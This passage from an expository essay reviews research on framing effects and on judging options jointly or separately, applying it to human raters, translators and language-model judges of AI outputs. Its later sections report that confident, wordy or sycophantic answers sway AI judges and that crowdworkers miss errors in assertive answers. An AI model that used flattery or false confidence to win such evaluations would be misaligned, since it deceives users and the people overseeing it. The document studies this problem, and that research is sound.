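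They make exceptions for a party dress, which other guests will compare with their own, and for college admissions, which aims to find the applicants with the most academic potential. AI answers involve both kinds of purpose. Most users read a single answer, so separate evaluation should be a better guide to whether they will like its length and tone. But a wrong drug dose can harm a reader who was happy with the answer. For accuracy, a comparison is more useful if it reveals a disagreement that the judge can then check.

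Comparison deserves more trust when it leads people to weigh an attribute they think should matter. Caviola and colleagues define evaluability bias as weighting an attribute by how easy it is to evaluate instead of by criteria that seem more relevant after reflection. By that standard, comparison helps donors who notice how many lives each charity saves, but not shoppers who choose a screen for differences in color they won't notice when using it. Researchers could ask people which attributes should matter, then show them options and see which attributes influence their choices.

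People's stated reasons are not a perfect guide either, because people may favor whatever is easiest to defend. Hsee and Zhang cite a study that offered people a small heart-shaped chocolate or a large one shaped like a cockroach. Most said they would choose the large one, but most also said they would enjoy the small one more.

Which judgment to trust also depends on who selected the options. McKenzie and colleagues argue that joint evaluation is probably better when the options are representative of what is available, but not when they are misleading. If most music dictionaries had 60,000 entries, a shop could still make one with 20,000 look comprehensive by placing it beside one with 10,000. Telling buyers the usual range would correct that impression. A selection can also mislead unintentionally. Two answers from the same AI model may both be unusually long, and a judge who has seen no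 others may take that length as normal.

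## Experiments that show one person both framings

Framing experiments are a cleaner test of whether comparison corrects mistakes than studies of dictionaries or job offers, because two descriptions of the same facts should lead to the same answer. If comparison does correct mistakes, the framing effect should disappear when a person sees both descriptions.

### The disease problem

The best-known framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The students chose between a program with a certain outcome and a gamble. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another of 155 read them described as deaths.

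| Version | Certain program | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that none do | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 78% |

If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so both groups chose between the same two programs. Yet the gamble was 50 percentage points more popular in the deaths version. Tversky and Kahneman also saw the reversal among university faculty and physicians.

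Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life counts a little less than the one before. Suppose again, for illustration, that a number of lives feels as large as its square root. Saving 200 people for certain then has a value of √200, or 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of a third of √600, or 8.2. In the deaths version, 400 certain deaths count as a loss of √400, or 20, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as a loss of two-thirds of √600, or 16.3. The certain program therefore looks better than the gamble when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but worse when they are described as deaths.

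In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave 365 Princeton students some of seven framing problems. Each student saw only one version of a given problem. All seven problems produced the expected framing effect. On the disease problem, 28% of students who read the lives-saved version chose the gamble, compared with 68% of those who read the deaths version.

Half the students also had to explain their choices, but this did not reduce the effect. For a choice between two cancer treatments, the effect was clear only among students who gave reasons. People can evidently think hard about one description without coming up with the other.

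### What removing the effect could mean

A researcher who shows people both versions could claim success on several grounds. The simplest is consistency, where each person chooses the same program both times. Another is convergence, where people who saw the lives-saved version first choose the gamble as often as people who saw the deaths version first. The most demanding is endorsement, where a person stands by the answer after noticing that the versions are equivalent.

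People can answer both framings consistently without the two groups' answers converging. If everyone repeated their first answer, nobody would be inconsistent, but the groups that saw different framings first would still differ as much as they did at the start, because the first framing would have determined both answers.

### People who answer both versions

LeBoeuf and Shafir tested this in a second experiment with 292 students. Each student answered both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with unrelated tasks in between. The programs had different names each time, so the repetition was less obvious. The students also answered two versions of a problem about rival political candidates, which differed in which candidate stood for the status quo.

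| | Disease problem | Candidates problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same option both times | 72% | 62% |
| Switched in the direction of the frames | 21% | 22% |
| Switched in the opposite direction | 7% | 16% |
| Gap between the groups, first answers | 32 points | 16 points |
| Gap between the groups, second answers | about 4 points | about 5 points |

According to LeBoeuf and Shafir, Frisch in 1993 and Stanovich and West in 1998 found similar proportions on the disease problem. So somewhat more than a quarter of people still switch when they see both versions. Some people seem to change their answers for no particular reason, since 7% moved against the frames. If such people are equally likely to move either way, the frame accounts for only about half of the switching on the disease problem.

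Framing had a large effect on the students' first answers, despite the high rate of consistency between their first and second answers. Among students who saw the lives-saved version first, 25% chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who saw the deaths version first. Nobody had seen a second version at that point, so this is an ordinary between-subjects framing effect. Many of the students who later gave consistent answers must therefore have been repeating a choice that the first frame had influenced.

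The last row of the table follows from the other percentages if the groups were equal in size. On the disease problem, 21% of students switched in the direction of the frames and 7% switched against it, so the deaths version raised the gamble's share by an average of 14 points across the two answers. The rise was 32 points in the first answers, so in the second answers the share must have been 4 points lower with the deaths version. Students who had started with the deaths version were still slightly more likely to gamble, although they were now reading about lives saved. With about 145 students in each group, chance could easily produce a gap that small.

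By the standard of convergence, the effect had almost disappeared, but this could have happened without the students seeing through either frame. If all the students had repeated their first answers, the gap would have stayed at 32 points, and if they had all forgotten the first question, it would have been about 32 points in the other direction. The actual result was close to halfway between. The students who repeated their first answers preserved the influence of the first frame, and most of those who switched moved with the second, so the two influences roughly canceled.

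Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, reports a much higher rate of inconsistency. Of 31 students who answered both versions of the disease problem in one session, 65% answered them differently. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the certain program) to 10 (definitely the gamble), so a student who moved from 4 to 5 counted as inconsistent despite leaning toward the same program both times. The 65% is therefore not comparable with the 28% who changed their choice at Princeton. The frame did matter, since the average answer rose from 4.4 in the lives-saved version to 6.4 in the deaths version.

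### Whether noticing the repetition helps

Consistency seems to depend on noticing that the questions are related. LeBoeuf and Shafir gave their students a questionnaire about how much they enjoy effortful thinking. On the disease problem, 79% of the students who scored above the median were consistent, compared with 65% of those below it. The frame affected both groups' first answers equally, but the high scorers were more likely to avoid contradicting themselves when they saw the second version. LeBoeuf and Shafir also cite a 2002 study by Levin and colleagues in which a week passed between the two versions. In that study, people who enjoy thinking were no more consistent than anyone else.

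Most people in Stanovich and West's 1998 experiment answered both versions of the disease problem consistently, and those who did had higher cognitive ability on average. In *Individual differences in reasoning* (2000), Stanovich and West argue that treating the versions alike is correct, since people tend to do so when they have the ability and time to understand the problem. LeBoeuf and Shafir object that the 1998 analysis did not report whether the first answers of people with higher ability were any less affected by the framing.

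Later evidence suggests they weren't. In seven studies reported in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and West found no correlation between cognitive ability and a long list of biases, including framing effects. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, this independence holds for between-subjects designs. Corbin and colleagues even reported in 2010 that people with greater working memory capacity showed a larger framing effect, though *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect* describes this as a surprising result from a fairly small sample.

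Framing effects can be measured even when the same person sees both framings with no delay or disguise. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018), in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, found this in three experiments covering both risky choices, like the disease problem, and attribute framing, in which only the description of a single feature changes. Researchers have usually hidden the repetition with delays or filler questions because they assumed that people who notice it will correct themselves, but hiding it gave no convincing benefit in these experiments.

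The experiments show that placing the two questions close together isn't enough to make everyone answer them alike, though it may still make the framing effect smaller than it is between groups. Aczel and colleagues suggest that some people may not regard the two versions as the same question, in which case different answers would be a poor measure of irrationality.

### Whether people think the versions deserve the same answer

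Frisch's students first answered 18 questions, which formed nine pairs. She then showed them both questions in each pair and asked whether the two situations should be treated the same way. The table shows four of the pairs.

| Pair | Answered the versions differently | Said they deserved different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The disease problem | 65% | 10% |
| How often to play tennis with a painful elbow, with or without having paid for a club membership | 77% | 73% |
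| What to pay for a beer from a fancy hotel or a run-down grocery store | 55% | 60% |
| The price at which to sell, or to buy, a bottle of old wine | 77% | 80% |

Frisch calls the disease problem a true framing effect, because people treat the versions differently while agreeing that they shouldn't. Frisch calls the tennis, beer and wine problems pseudo framing effects. Most of these students thought the money already spent on a membership was relevant, though economists may disagree, so they had nothing to correct. With 31 students the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between 10% and 73% is too wide to be explained by the small sample.

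Stanovich and West describe a common defense of people who switch. Several critics argued in the 1980s that "200 people will be saved" naturally means 200 or more, since rescuers might save others later, while "400 people will die" has no such implication. Someone who reads the sentences this way can choose the certain program in one version and the gamble in the other without contradiction. Only about three of Frisch's 31 students thought the versions should be treated differently, which is evidence against this defense. The evidence isn't decisive, because students may have realized that the numbers were exact only when they saw the sentences together.

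Even if everyone agreed that the versions are equivalent, that would not settle which program to choose. Someone who picks the certain program both times is as consistent as someone who picks the gamble both times. Frisch asks which of a person's two answers shows their real preference. These experiments cannot show this, because students who noticed a contradiction were not asked which choice they would keep, or why.

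### Both descriptions in one question

Researchers can prevent people from repeating their first answer by putting both descriptions in one question. The question can state that under the program with the certain outcome, 200 people will live and 400 will die. Each person then answers only once and has no earlier choice to remember.

It's hard to predict how people will choose when they see both framings. Tversky and Kahneman's theory explains choices once a person has adopted a reference point, but a combined description supplies two. In the disease problem, if 53% chose the gamble, the midpoint between the two groups' answers, everyone could have weighed the gains against the losses. Or half could have thought only about survivors and the other half only about deaths, in which case framing would still affect each person as much as before.

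There is some reason to doubt that people combine information just because they can see all of it. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 150 people made two choices presented together:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

Most people (73%) chose the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the other two options, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so are $10 better whether you win or lose. When the researchers showed the combined figures to 86 other people, all of them chose the better pair.

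Most people seem to have handled the decisions one at a time, even though the instructions had told them to look at both before choosing and the arithmetic was easy. LeBoeuf and Shafir similarly argue that people who know both framings usually can't merge them, and instead switch back and forth, much as a drawing of a wire cube seems to face first one way and then the other.

Experiments with combined descriptions usually involve medical choices. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found that people favored surgery over radiation more when they read about the chance of living instead of the chance of dying. In a widely used version of the problem, 10 of every 100 surgery patients die during or soon after the operation, but more surgery patients than radiation patients are alive five years later. Surgery's early deaths are harder to overlook when the description gives mortality figures. Among LeBoeuf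 and Shafir's students, 27% chose radiation after reading survival figures and 51% after reading mortality figures.

In 1988 McNeil, Pauker and Tversky tried scenarios that combined both framings. LeBoeuf and Shafir list this among the approaches that have had some success in avoiding framing effects. However, a later trial shows that answers can still be unbalanced even when the framing effect is reduced.

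In *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding and Hypothetical Treatment Choices* (2002), Armstrong and colleagues randomly assigned 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia to see a graph of survival over time, a graph of deaths over time, or both. People who saw only deaths were less likely to favor preventive surgery than people in either of the other groups. The choices of people who saw both graphs were therefore close to those of people who saw only survival, not midway between the other two groups.

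The same trial suggests that adding a survival graph may have helped people by giving them a version they could read correctly. People who saw only the graph of deaths made more mistakes on questions about the information than people who saw both graphs. If so, part of the original framing effect came from misunderstanding, which a clearer single graph would also have corrected.

Some researchers use a question that includes both framings as a neutral baseline. Druckman did this in a 2001 experiment to estimate what people prefer when neither frame dominates. This works if both descriptions are equally easy to understand and notice. Otherwise, the baseline will lean toward one of them.

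### What a speaker's choice of frame reveals

Sher and McKenzie, who made a similar argument about joint-separate reversals, dispute the premise of the studies so far that the frame should have no effect. In work from 2006 and in the chapter *Framing effects and rationality*, they point out that a listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent statements, because speakers don't choose their words at random.

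McKenzie and colleagues review evidence that people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, and to describe a new treatment by its survival rate if more patients survive with it than with the old one. Listeners seem to know this, because they infer that a treatment works relatively well when they hear its survival rate, and that a project is late when they hear how much time has passed instead of how much remains.

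A 2017 basketball experiment by Leong and colleagues indicates that such inferences help cause the framing effect. People who read the percentage of shots a player made gave lower estimates of how many shots the average player makes than people who read the percentage missed. When the researchers gave new participants these estimates and a neutral description of the player, their ratings showed the usual framing effect. Preventing people from drawing the inference weakened the effect but did not remove it, so the speaker's implied opinion probably explains only part of it.

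*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to gender stereotypes. Compared with a sentence that names boys first, "Girls are just as good as boys at math" leads some people to think that boys have more natural skill. Both sentences describe the two groups as equal, but the group named second serves as the standard. Holmes and colleagues propose that the effect depends on a listener's ability to pick up that implication, so it would result from understanding language well.

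If this account is right, the framing effect should shrink when people see both frames, even if nobody has corrected a mistake. A speaker who gives both the survival rate and the mortality rate has not favored either, so the wording no longer hints at an opinion. Answers should settle where they would have been without a hint, which might or might not be halfway between the two frames. A speaker can still hint at an opinion in other ways, such as by giving the survival rate first or in larger type.

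The older explanation, that positive words bring positive thoughts to mind, also predicts a smaller effect when people read both descriptions, so a both-frames condition can't easily distinguish the two explanations. A better test would show each person one frame and tell some of them that a coin toss had selected it. Those people would have no reason to treat the choice of frame as a hint, but "survival" would still be a more pleasant word than "mortality".

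### Competing arguments in politics

Political researchers often use "frame" to mean an argument that draws attention to one side of an issue. A newspaper can present an extremist group's planned rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Because these frames are not equivalent descriptions, a reader who supports the rally after one article and opposes it after the other may just have been reminded of something that matters. Druckman (2001) reviewed this research and found a few isolated signs of incompetence, but concluded that citizens mostly use frames in a well-reasoned way.

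Studies of political framing are still useful evidence about what happens when people see two sides together. Sniderman and Theriault argued in 2004 that competing frames largely cancel out. In their experiments, people who read only one argument tended to move toward it, but people who read both tended to choose the side that fit their values. Choosing by values is closer to endorsement than anything in the disease experiments.

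In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested adults and students on the rally and on a plan to manage urban growth, varying the strength of the arguments and how often people saw them. Strength mattered more than repetition. Competition between frames changed their influence but did not eliminate it. When people saw a strong frame and a weak one, their opinions tended to follow the strong one.

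Whether that is a good outcome depends on what makes a frame strong. Chong and Druckman measured strength by how persuasive people found an argument, and people can be persuaded by an appeal to fear as well as by a relevant fact. Presenting both frames therefore doesn't guarantee that they influence the reader equally. One of two equivalent descriptions could also have more influence if it is more vivid or, as with Armstrong and colleagues' graphs, easier to understand.

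### Opposed arguments from AI systems

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people or AI judges to assess an AI output under both framings of the same facts. Such an experiment would not be difficult. Some judges would read that a medical chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly, others that it gets 5% wrong, and a third group would read both. To learn more than the Princeton study could, the researchers would need to record first answers separately and ask judges who answered inconsistently which answer they stand by.

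The closest evidence comes from research on debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues asked judges to answer difficult questions about a text that only the advisers had read. The advisers could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time with two opposed human advisers and 74% of the time with one. The advantage was smaller with AI advisers, which were less skilled at the time.

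Later studies used stronger language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues report that human judges reached 88% accuracy after reading AI debates, compared with 60% when they read no arguments. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of hearing opposed arguments from the benefit of hearing any arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and colleagues, directly compares two AI advisers with one. People judged claims about Covid-19 and climate change up to about 10% more accurately with two advisers.

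In 2022 Parrish and colleagues also asked people questions about a text they had not read, and gave them one written argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make people more accurate, but selected extracts from the text did. Unlike the advisers in Michael and colleagues' study, the people who wrote these arguments could not reply to each other. The difference between the studies suggests that judges benefit more from evidence they can trust and from hearing one side answer the other than from just being given two sides.

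Debate between opposed advisers differs from showing a person two descriptions of one fact. Opposed advisers disagree about what is true, so at least one of them is wrong and a good judge should favor one side. A good judge should give a survival rate and the matching mortality rate the same weight, because both are true. The judge could also work out either rate from the other by subtraction, whereas debate can add new facts. For example, an adviser may quote a line that contradicts an opponent, exposing an error the judge could not have found by comparing two polished answers.

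## Experiments with people who rate AI outputs

In most of the debate studies, the researchers knew the correct answer to each question. People who rate AI outputs for training usually judge how good an answer is overall, and often nobody has an answer key. Experiments with these raters can show whether people judge differently when they see two outputs instead of one, but seldom which judgment is better.

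### Ratings and choices for the same answers

The main experiment in *Peering Through Preferences*, from 2023, was an early direct test. Thirteen crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) rated 1,000 answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the same answers in 500 pairs and chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. Current models far outperform Alpaca-7B, so the experiment's exact figures may not apply to today's answers.

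Four people judged each item. The researchers combined three of the four judgments, then converted the ratings into rankings, so that an answer rated 5 ranked above one rated 4. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of results.

| | Chose the first answer | Called them equal | Chose the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer rated higher | 13.1% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| Equal ratings | 12.4% | 13.3% | 15.1% |
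| Second answer rated higher | 6.4% | 9.3% | 14.2% |

Ratings and choices disagreed on 59.4% of pairs, but most of these disagreements were mild. In 45.0% of all pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of all pairs, or about 34% of the 41.5% in which both produced a winner. The number of ties also depended on the instructions, since choosers were told to use the "equal" option sparingly.

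People who used the same method disagreed with each other about as much as the ratings disagreed with the choices. The researchers compared a fourth person's choices with the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one of the two was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Agreement between the ratings and the choices, scored the same way, was 63.1%. Unrelated answers with the same proportions of ties and winners would score about 56%.

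Most of the 59.4% may therefore be ordinary noise in judgments of similar answers. The method could still have had some effect, because two judgments that each combine the views of three people should agree more often than one person agrees with a combined judgment. Some of the disagreement could also come from the choosers and raters being different people.

It's also unclear which features matter more when people compare answers. According to the paper's abstract, people rated dense answers higher but favored accuracy when choosing between two. The worked example in the text suggests the opposite. The request was for a fill-in-the-blank question of at most 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". One answer was short and followed some of the instructions, while the other was a longer story about sharing an orange that broke most of them.

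People who rated one answer at a time gave the short answer 4, 4 and 5, and the story 2, 1 and 2. They mainly complained that instructions weren't followed. But two of the three people who saw both answers chose the story, one because the short answer was boring in comparison. Neither answer contained a blank, so those two may have decided that both had failed and picked the more entertaining one.

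One pair can't establish a general tendency, and people showed no preference for longer answers across the larger set of judgments. The chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings did not rise with length. The researchers had capped the answers at 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, which left little room for padding.

### Effects on training and testing

The same study tested whether the method of judging affects which kind of training looks successful. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both made by GPT-3.5 because they had too few from people. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new requests, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest.

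People judged the selected answers against those of an OpenAI model, either by choosing between the two or by rating each alone. Alpaca's ordinary answers were the baseline. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

| | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| People chose between answers | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| People rated each answer alone | 5.0 | 4.3 |

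A developer who tested with choices would conclude that training on choices was about twice as effective, while one who tested with ratings would see almost no difference. If users' experience is closer to separate evaluation, the 11.2-point gain may overstate the benefit to them.

Some of this contrast may be due to chance, because a win rate based on 553 requests has a standard error of up to about two percentage points. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 was the judge, but this is weak confirmation because GPT-3.5 also supplied the training data.

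### One output at a time or several

Choosing and rating differ in both evaluation mode and response scale, so the main experiment can't separate their effects. In the study's appendix experiment, which kept the scale constant, single and paired ratings still disagreed in 58% of cases, so the difference in scale seems to explain little of the disagreement.

The evaluation mode may not have caused all of the disagreement. The researchers would have needed a second set of single ratings to measure how often two groups disagree when both see one answer at a time. In the main experiment, a person's rating differed from the mean of three others' ratings by an average of 1.08 points. Where one answer was rated higher but the other was chosen, their ratings were only 1.28 points apart, so noise could easily have reversed many rankings. The appendix also doesn't specify whether the annotators were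 people or GPT-3.5.

Translation provides better tests, because professional translators can check an output against the original text. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the same three translators marked errors in each translation, both on its own and beside another translation of the same passage. The two procedures gave the same ranking or tie for 62% of pairs of Chinese–English translations and 65% of pairs of English–German translations. But in all ten pairs of translation systems, the same system came out ahead overall under both procedures, so the changes in individual judgments seem to have largely canceled out.

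Translators marked errors more consistently when they saw translations side by side. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same mistake, translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. For English–German, the rates were 45% and 79%.

Translators also marked more major accuracy errors in the Chinese–English translations when they saw two at once. They had earlier classified some of these errors as problems of style or terminology, but a review of 50 passages found many that they had not marked at all. A second translation may have helped them notice a mistake, especially if only one of the two contained it.

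However, English–German translations showed no similar increase. Also, the translators judged the translations one at a time in 2023 and side by side in 2024, so they may have improved with practice or remembered some of the texts.

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, avoided this problem by randomizing the order of the conditions. Professional translators marked errors in English–Japanese translations and scored each translation from 0 to 100. They saw one, two, three or four translations on the screen at a time, with the same scale and interface throughout. Nine of the translations came from machine translation systems, including general-purpose language models, and one from a professional translator.

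| Translations on screen | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the human translation | 75.5 | 81.2 | 81.3 | 81.1 |
| Average score of CommandA-MT, an AI system | 76.5 | 82.2 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| Gap between the best and worst average scores | 22.4 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 16.5 |
| Errors marked per passage | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Average difference between two translators' scores | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
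| Seconds spent per passage | 78 | 55 | 54 | 59 |

The human translation ranked fifth when translators saw one translation at a time, but third when they saw three or four at once. This looks like a joint-separate reversal, because the human translation scored lower than CommandA-MT when translators saw one at a time and higher when they saw several. But the shift of about four points could be due to chance, and Zouhar and colleagues don't report testing it. It's also unclear which ranking is right without an independent measure of quality.

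In the one-at-a-time condition, each translator still saw every translation of a document in turn and could go back to change earlier scores, so this was not pure separate evaluation. The effects might have been larger if different people had seen different translations.

A translation's score depended little on the other translations shown with it. Appearing beside a stronger translation lowered the score by about half a point out of 100 on average.

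Translators marked fewer errors when they saw several translations, which is hard to reconcile with the extra accuracy errors that Song and colleagues found. The translators may have read less carefully when there was more text, or stopped marking trivial errors once they saw that every translation had some. A list of known errors would help researchers tell these explanations apart.

### Agreement and accuracy

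Researchers who recommend comparison often do so because it makes judges agree more. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when judges agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. When translators marked errors in two translations side by side instead of one at a time, alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German. When translators only had to say which translation was better, alpha was 0.24 for both language pairs, so most of the English–German improvement depended on having them mark specific errors as they compared.

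Other studies also favor comparison for its reliability or cost. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) reports 47,320 human comparisons of answers to search topics, some written by people and some by language models. It describes the comparisons as reliable and cost-effective relative to single ratings.

A study of paintings shows a clearer difference in agreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared pairs of the same paintings on those qualities. The experts' rankings agreed more when based on comparisons than when based on ratings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.80 for comparisons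 and 0.70 for ratings.

The five-point scale may explain part of that difference, because it can sort 50 paintings into only five groups, whereas each expert compared a painting with about 24 others on each quality. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equal, but ratings on a finer scale might have agreed better.

The researchers also did a rough test of whether the rankings were correct. The experts discussed the paintings' overall quality and sorted them into high, medium and low groups. When the researchers took one painting from each group, the rankings based on comparisons put the three in the expected order 92% of the time, against 86% for the rankings based on ratings. This is closer to a measure of accuracy, but a prejudice shared by all the experts would count as correct.

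Comparison can increase agreement between raters simply by removing differences in how they use a scale. If a strict rater gives two answers 3 and 2, and a lenient rater gives them 7 and 6, their scores are far apart but they would choose the same answer. This is an advantage because differences in strictness have nothing to do with the answers.

But judges will also agree more if comparison draws everyone's attention to the same irrelevant feature. If a share p of people favor one of two answers, the chance that two randomly chosen people agree is

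p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose 60% of people who see the answers separately favor a polished but wrong answer over a plain, correct one. Two people chosen at random then agree 52% of the time. If seeing the answers side by side makes the polish more noticeable and 90% favor the wrong answer, agreement rises to 82%, while the share who favor the correct answer falls from 40% to 10%. Agreement would also be 82% if 90% favored the correct answer, so agreement alone can't distinguish the two cases.

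Scores can also agree more closely because judges use a narrower range of the scale. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, the average difference between two translators' scores fell from 20 points when they saw one translation at a time to 17 when they saw three. But the gap between the best and worst systems' scores shrank by a similar proportion, so disagreement relative to that gap stayed about the same. Relative disagreement was larger with two or four translations on the screen than with one.

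Other measures in that study support this reading. System rankings calculated from random parts of the data matched the full ranking about equally well in every condition. Translators who scored the same translation twice were no more consistent with three translations on the screen than with one. The strongest practical argument for showing several translations is probably that it saves time.

### Confident answers that contain errors

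An older study shows that people can agree fairly well and still miss errors. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed language models to answer requests in different tones, some authoritative and persuasive, others cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers saw two answers at a time and marked which kinds of error each contained. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error.

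Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones. Crowdworkers thought cautious answers contained more errors than answers in the models' ordinary tone, whereas the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. These results exclude answers in which the model refused the request.

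The researchers' own checks are imperfect, but the main result would be wrong only if crowdworkers were better than the researchers at finding factual errors. In an earlier part of the study, crowdworkers' agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Hosking and colleagues describe as good. A developer who looked only at that figure might conclude that crowdworkers were reliable fact-checkers.

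Crowdworkers also seemed to infer one fault from another. The researchers sometimes paired an answer with one written for a different request. The crowdworkers correctly rated the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time, but they were also more likely to mark it as factually wrong, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. This fits the theory that people who can't easily judge one attribute infer it from another.

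Other crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality. In the earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered these ratings much less than refusals did. Answers that seemed more assertive also received higher quality ratings (correlation 0.68), although being good may itself make an answer seem more assertive.

Crowdworkers always saw two answers at once, so the experiment shows that a confident tone still influences people in joint evaluation. It can't show whether comparison weakens or strengthens that influence. To find out, researchers could plant known errors in confident and cautious answers, randomly assign people to see one answer or two, and count how many errors each group finds.

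### Preferred reports that covered less

People who compare AI outputs don't always favor the longer or more complete one. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a team's entry in an annual evaluation of search systems by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The systems searched a large collection of documents and wrote reports with citations. Human assessors compared reports side by side, including those from two of the team's systems, one using the open-weight model GLM-5 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

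The GLM-5 system did better in the human comparisons on 13 of the first 17 topics (p = .006). But its reports fully covered 82% of the items on the organizers' checklists of what a good report should include, while the other system's covered 89%. On school safety, the GLM-5 report covered only a third of the items but won 13 of its 14 comparisons. The other system's report covered five-sixths and won six of its 14, with two ties.

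The GLM-5 reports averaged 805 words, compared with 951 for the other system, and were easier to read on all 17 topics according to a standard formula. But assessors did not favor the GLM-5 system more strongly on topics where its reports were shorter or easier to read by a wider margin, so it's unclear whether either feature caused the preference. The systems may also have differed in tone or organization.

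The evidence doesn't show that comparison caused assessors to overlook missing information, because nobody rated the reports one at a time. Human preferences conflicted with a checklist, and a language model labeled which checklist items each report covered. A report that includes more items also isn't necessarily more useful.

For another 25 topics, the organizers had assessors use source documents to list the facts a report should contain before comparing the reports. This time the GPT-5.6 Sol system did better, though the difference could be due to chance (p = .11). Making the list may have helped assessors notice missing facts, much as learning the usual range of distortion ratings helped Hsee's students judge a CD changer. But the topics changed along with the procedure, so either could explain the different result.

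## Experiments with AI models as judges

AI judges make it easier to isolate how comparison changes the influence of an irrelevant feature. Researchers can have one language model rewrite hundreds of answers in a more confident tone, then have another model judge every version both separately and side by side. The same judge can also score two answers independently more easily than a person can, because a language model normally retains nothing from one prompt to the next.

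In the usual experiment, researchers give the judge a criterion, such as whether an answer follows formatting instructions. They then alter something unrelated to the criterion and check whether the verdict changes, both when the judge scores answers one at a time (pointwise) and when it compares two (pairwise).

### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested three distractor features: assertiveness (confident, authoritative phrasing), prolixity (longer and more elaborate wording) and sycophancy (an overly agreeable or flattering tone). The judges were four open-weight models from 2024, two small and two large. In pointwise scoring, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7. In pairwise comparison, they chose between two answers or declared a tie, and the researchers combined the results from both orders of presentation.

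One dataset contained 400 requests, each with a question and three formatting instructions that a simple program can check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed every instruction and versions of them with a distractor added, so the two answers in each pair were equally good by the stated criterion.

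The other dataset was MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six older chatbots. No program can check these answers, so the researchers first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to include a distractor, and counted how often the rewritten answer won. The table shows how often judges switched their preference in this way, averaged over the three distractors, and how often they called the equally good answers in the first dataset a tie.

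| Judge | Flips, pointwise | Flips, pairwise | Ties, pointwise | Ties, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, a distractor flipped about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of pointwise ones. The larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones.

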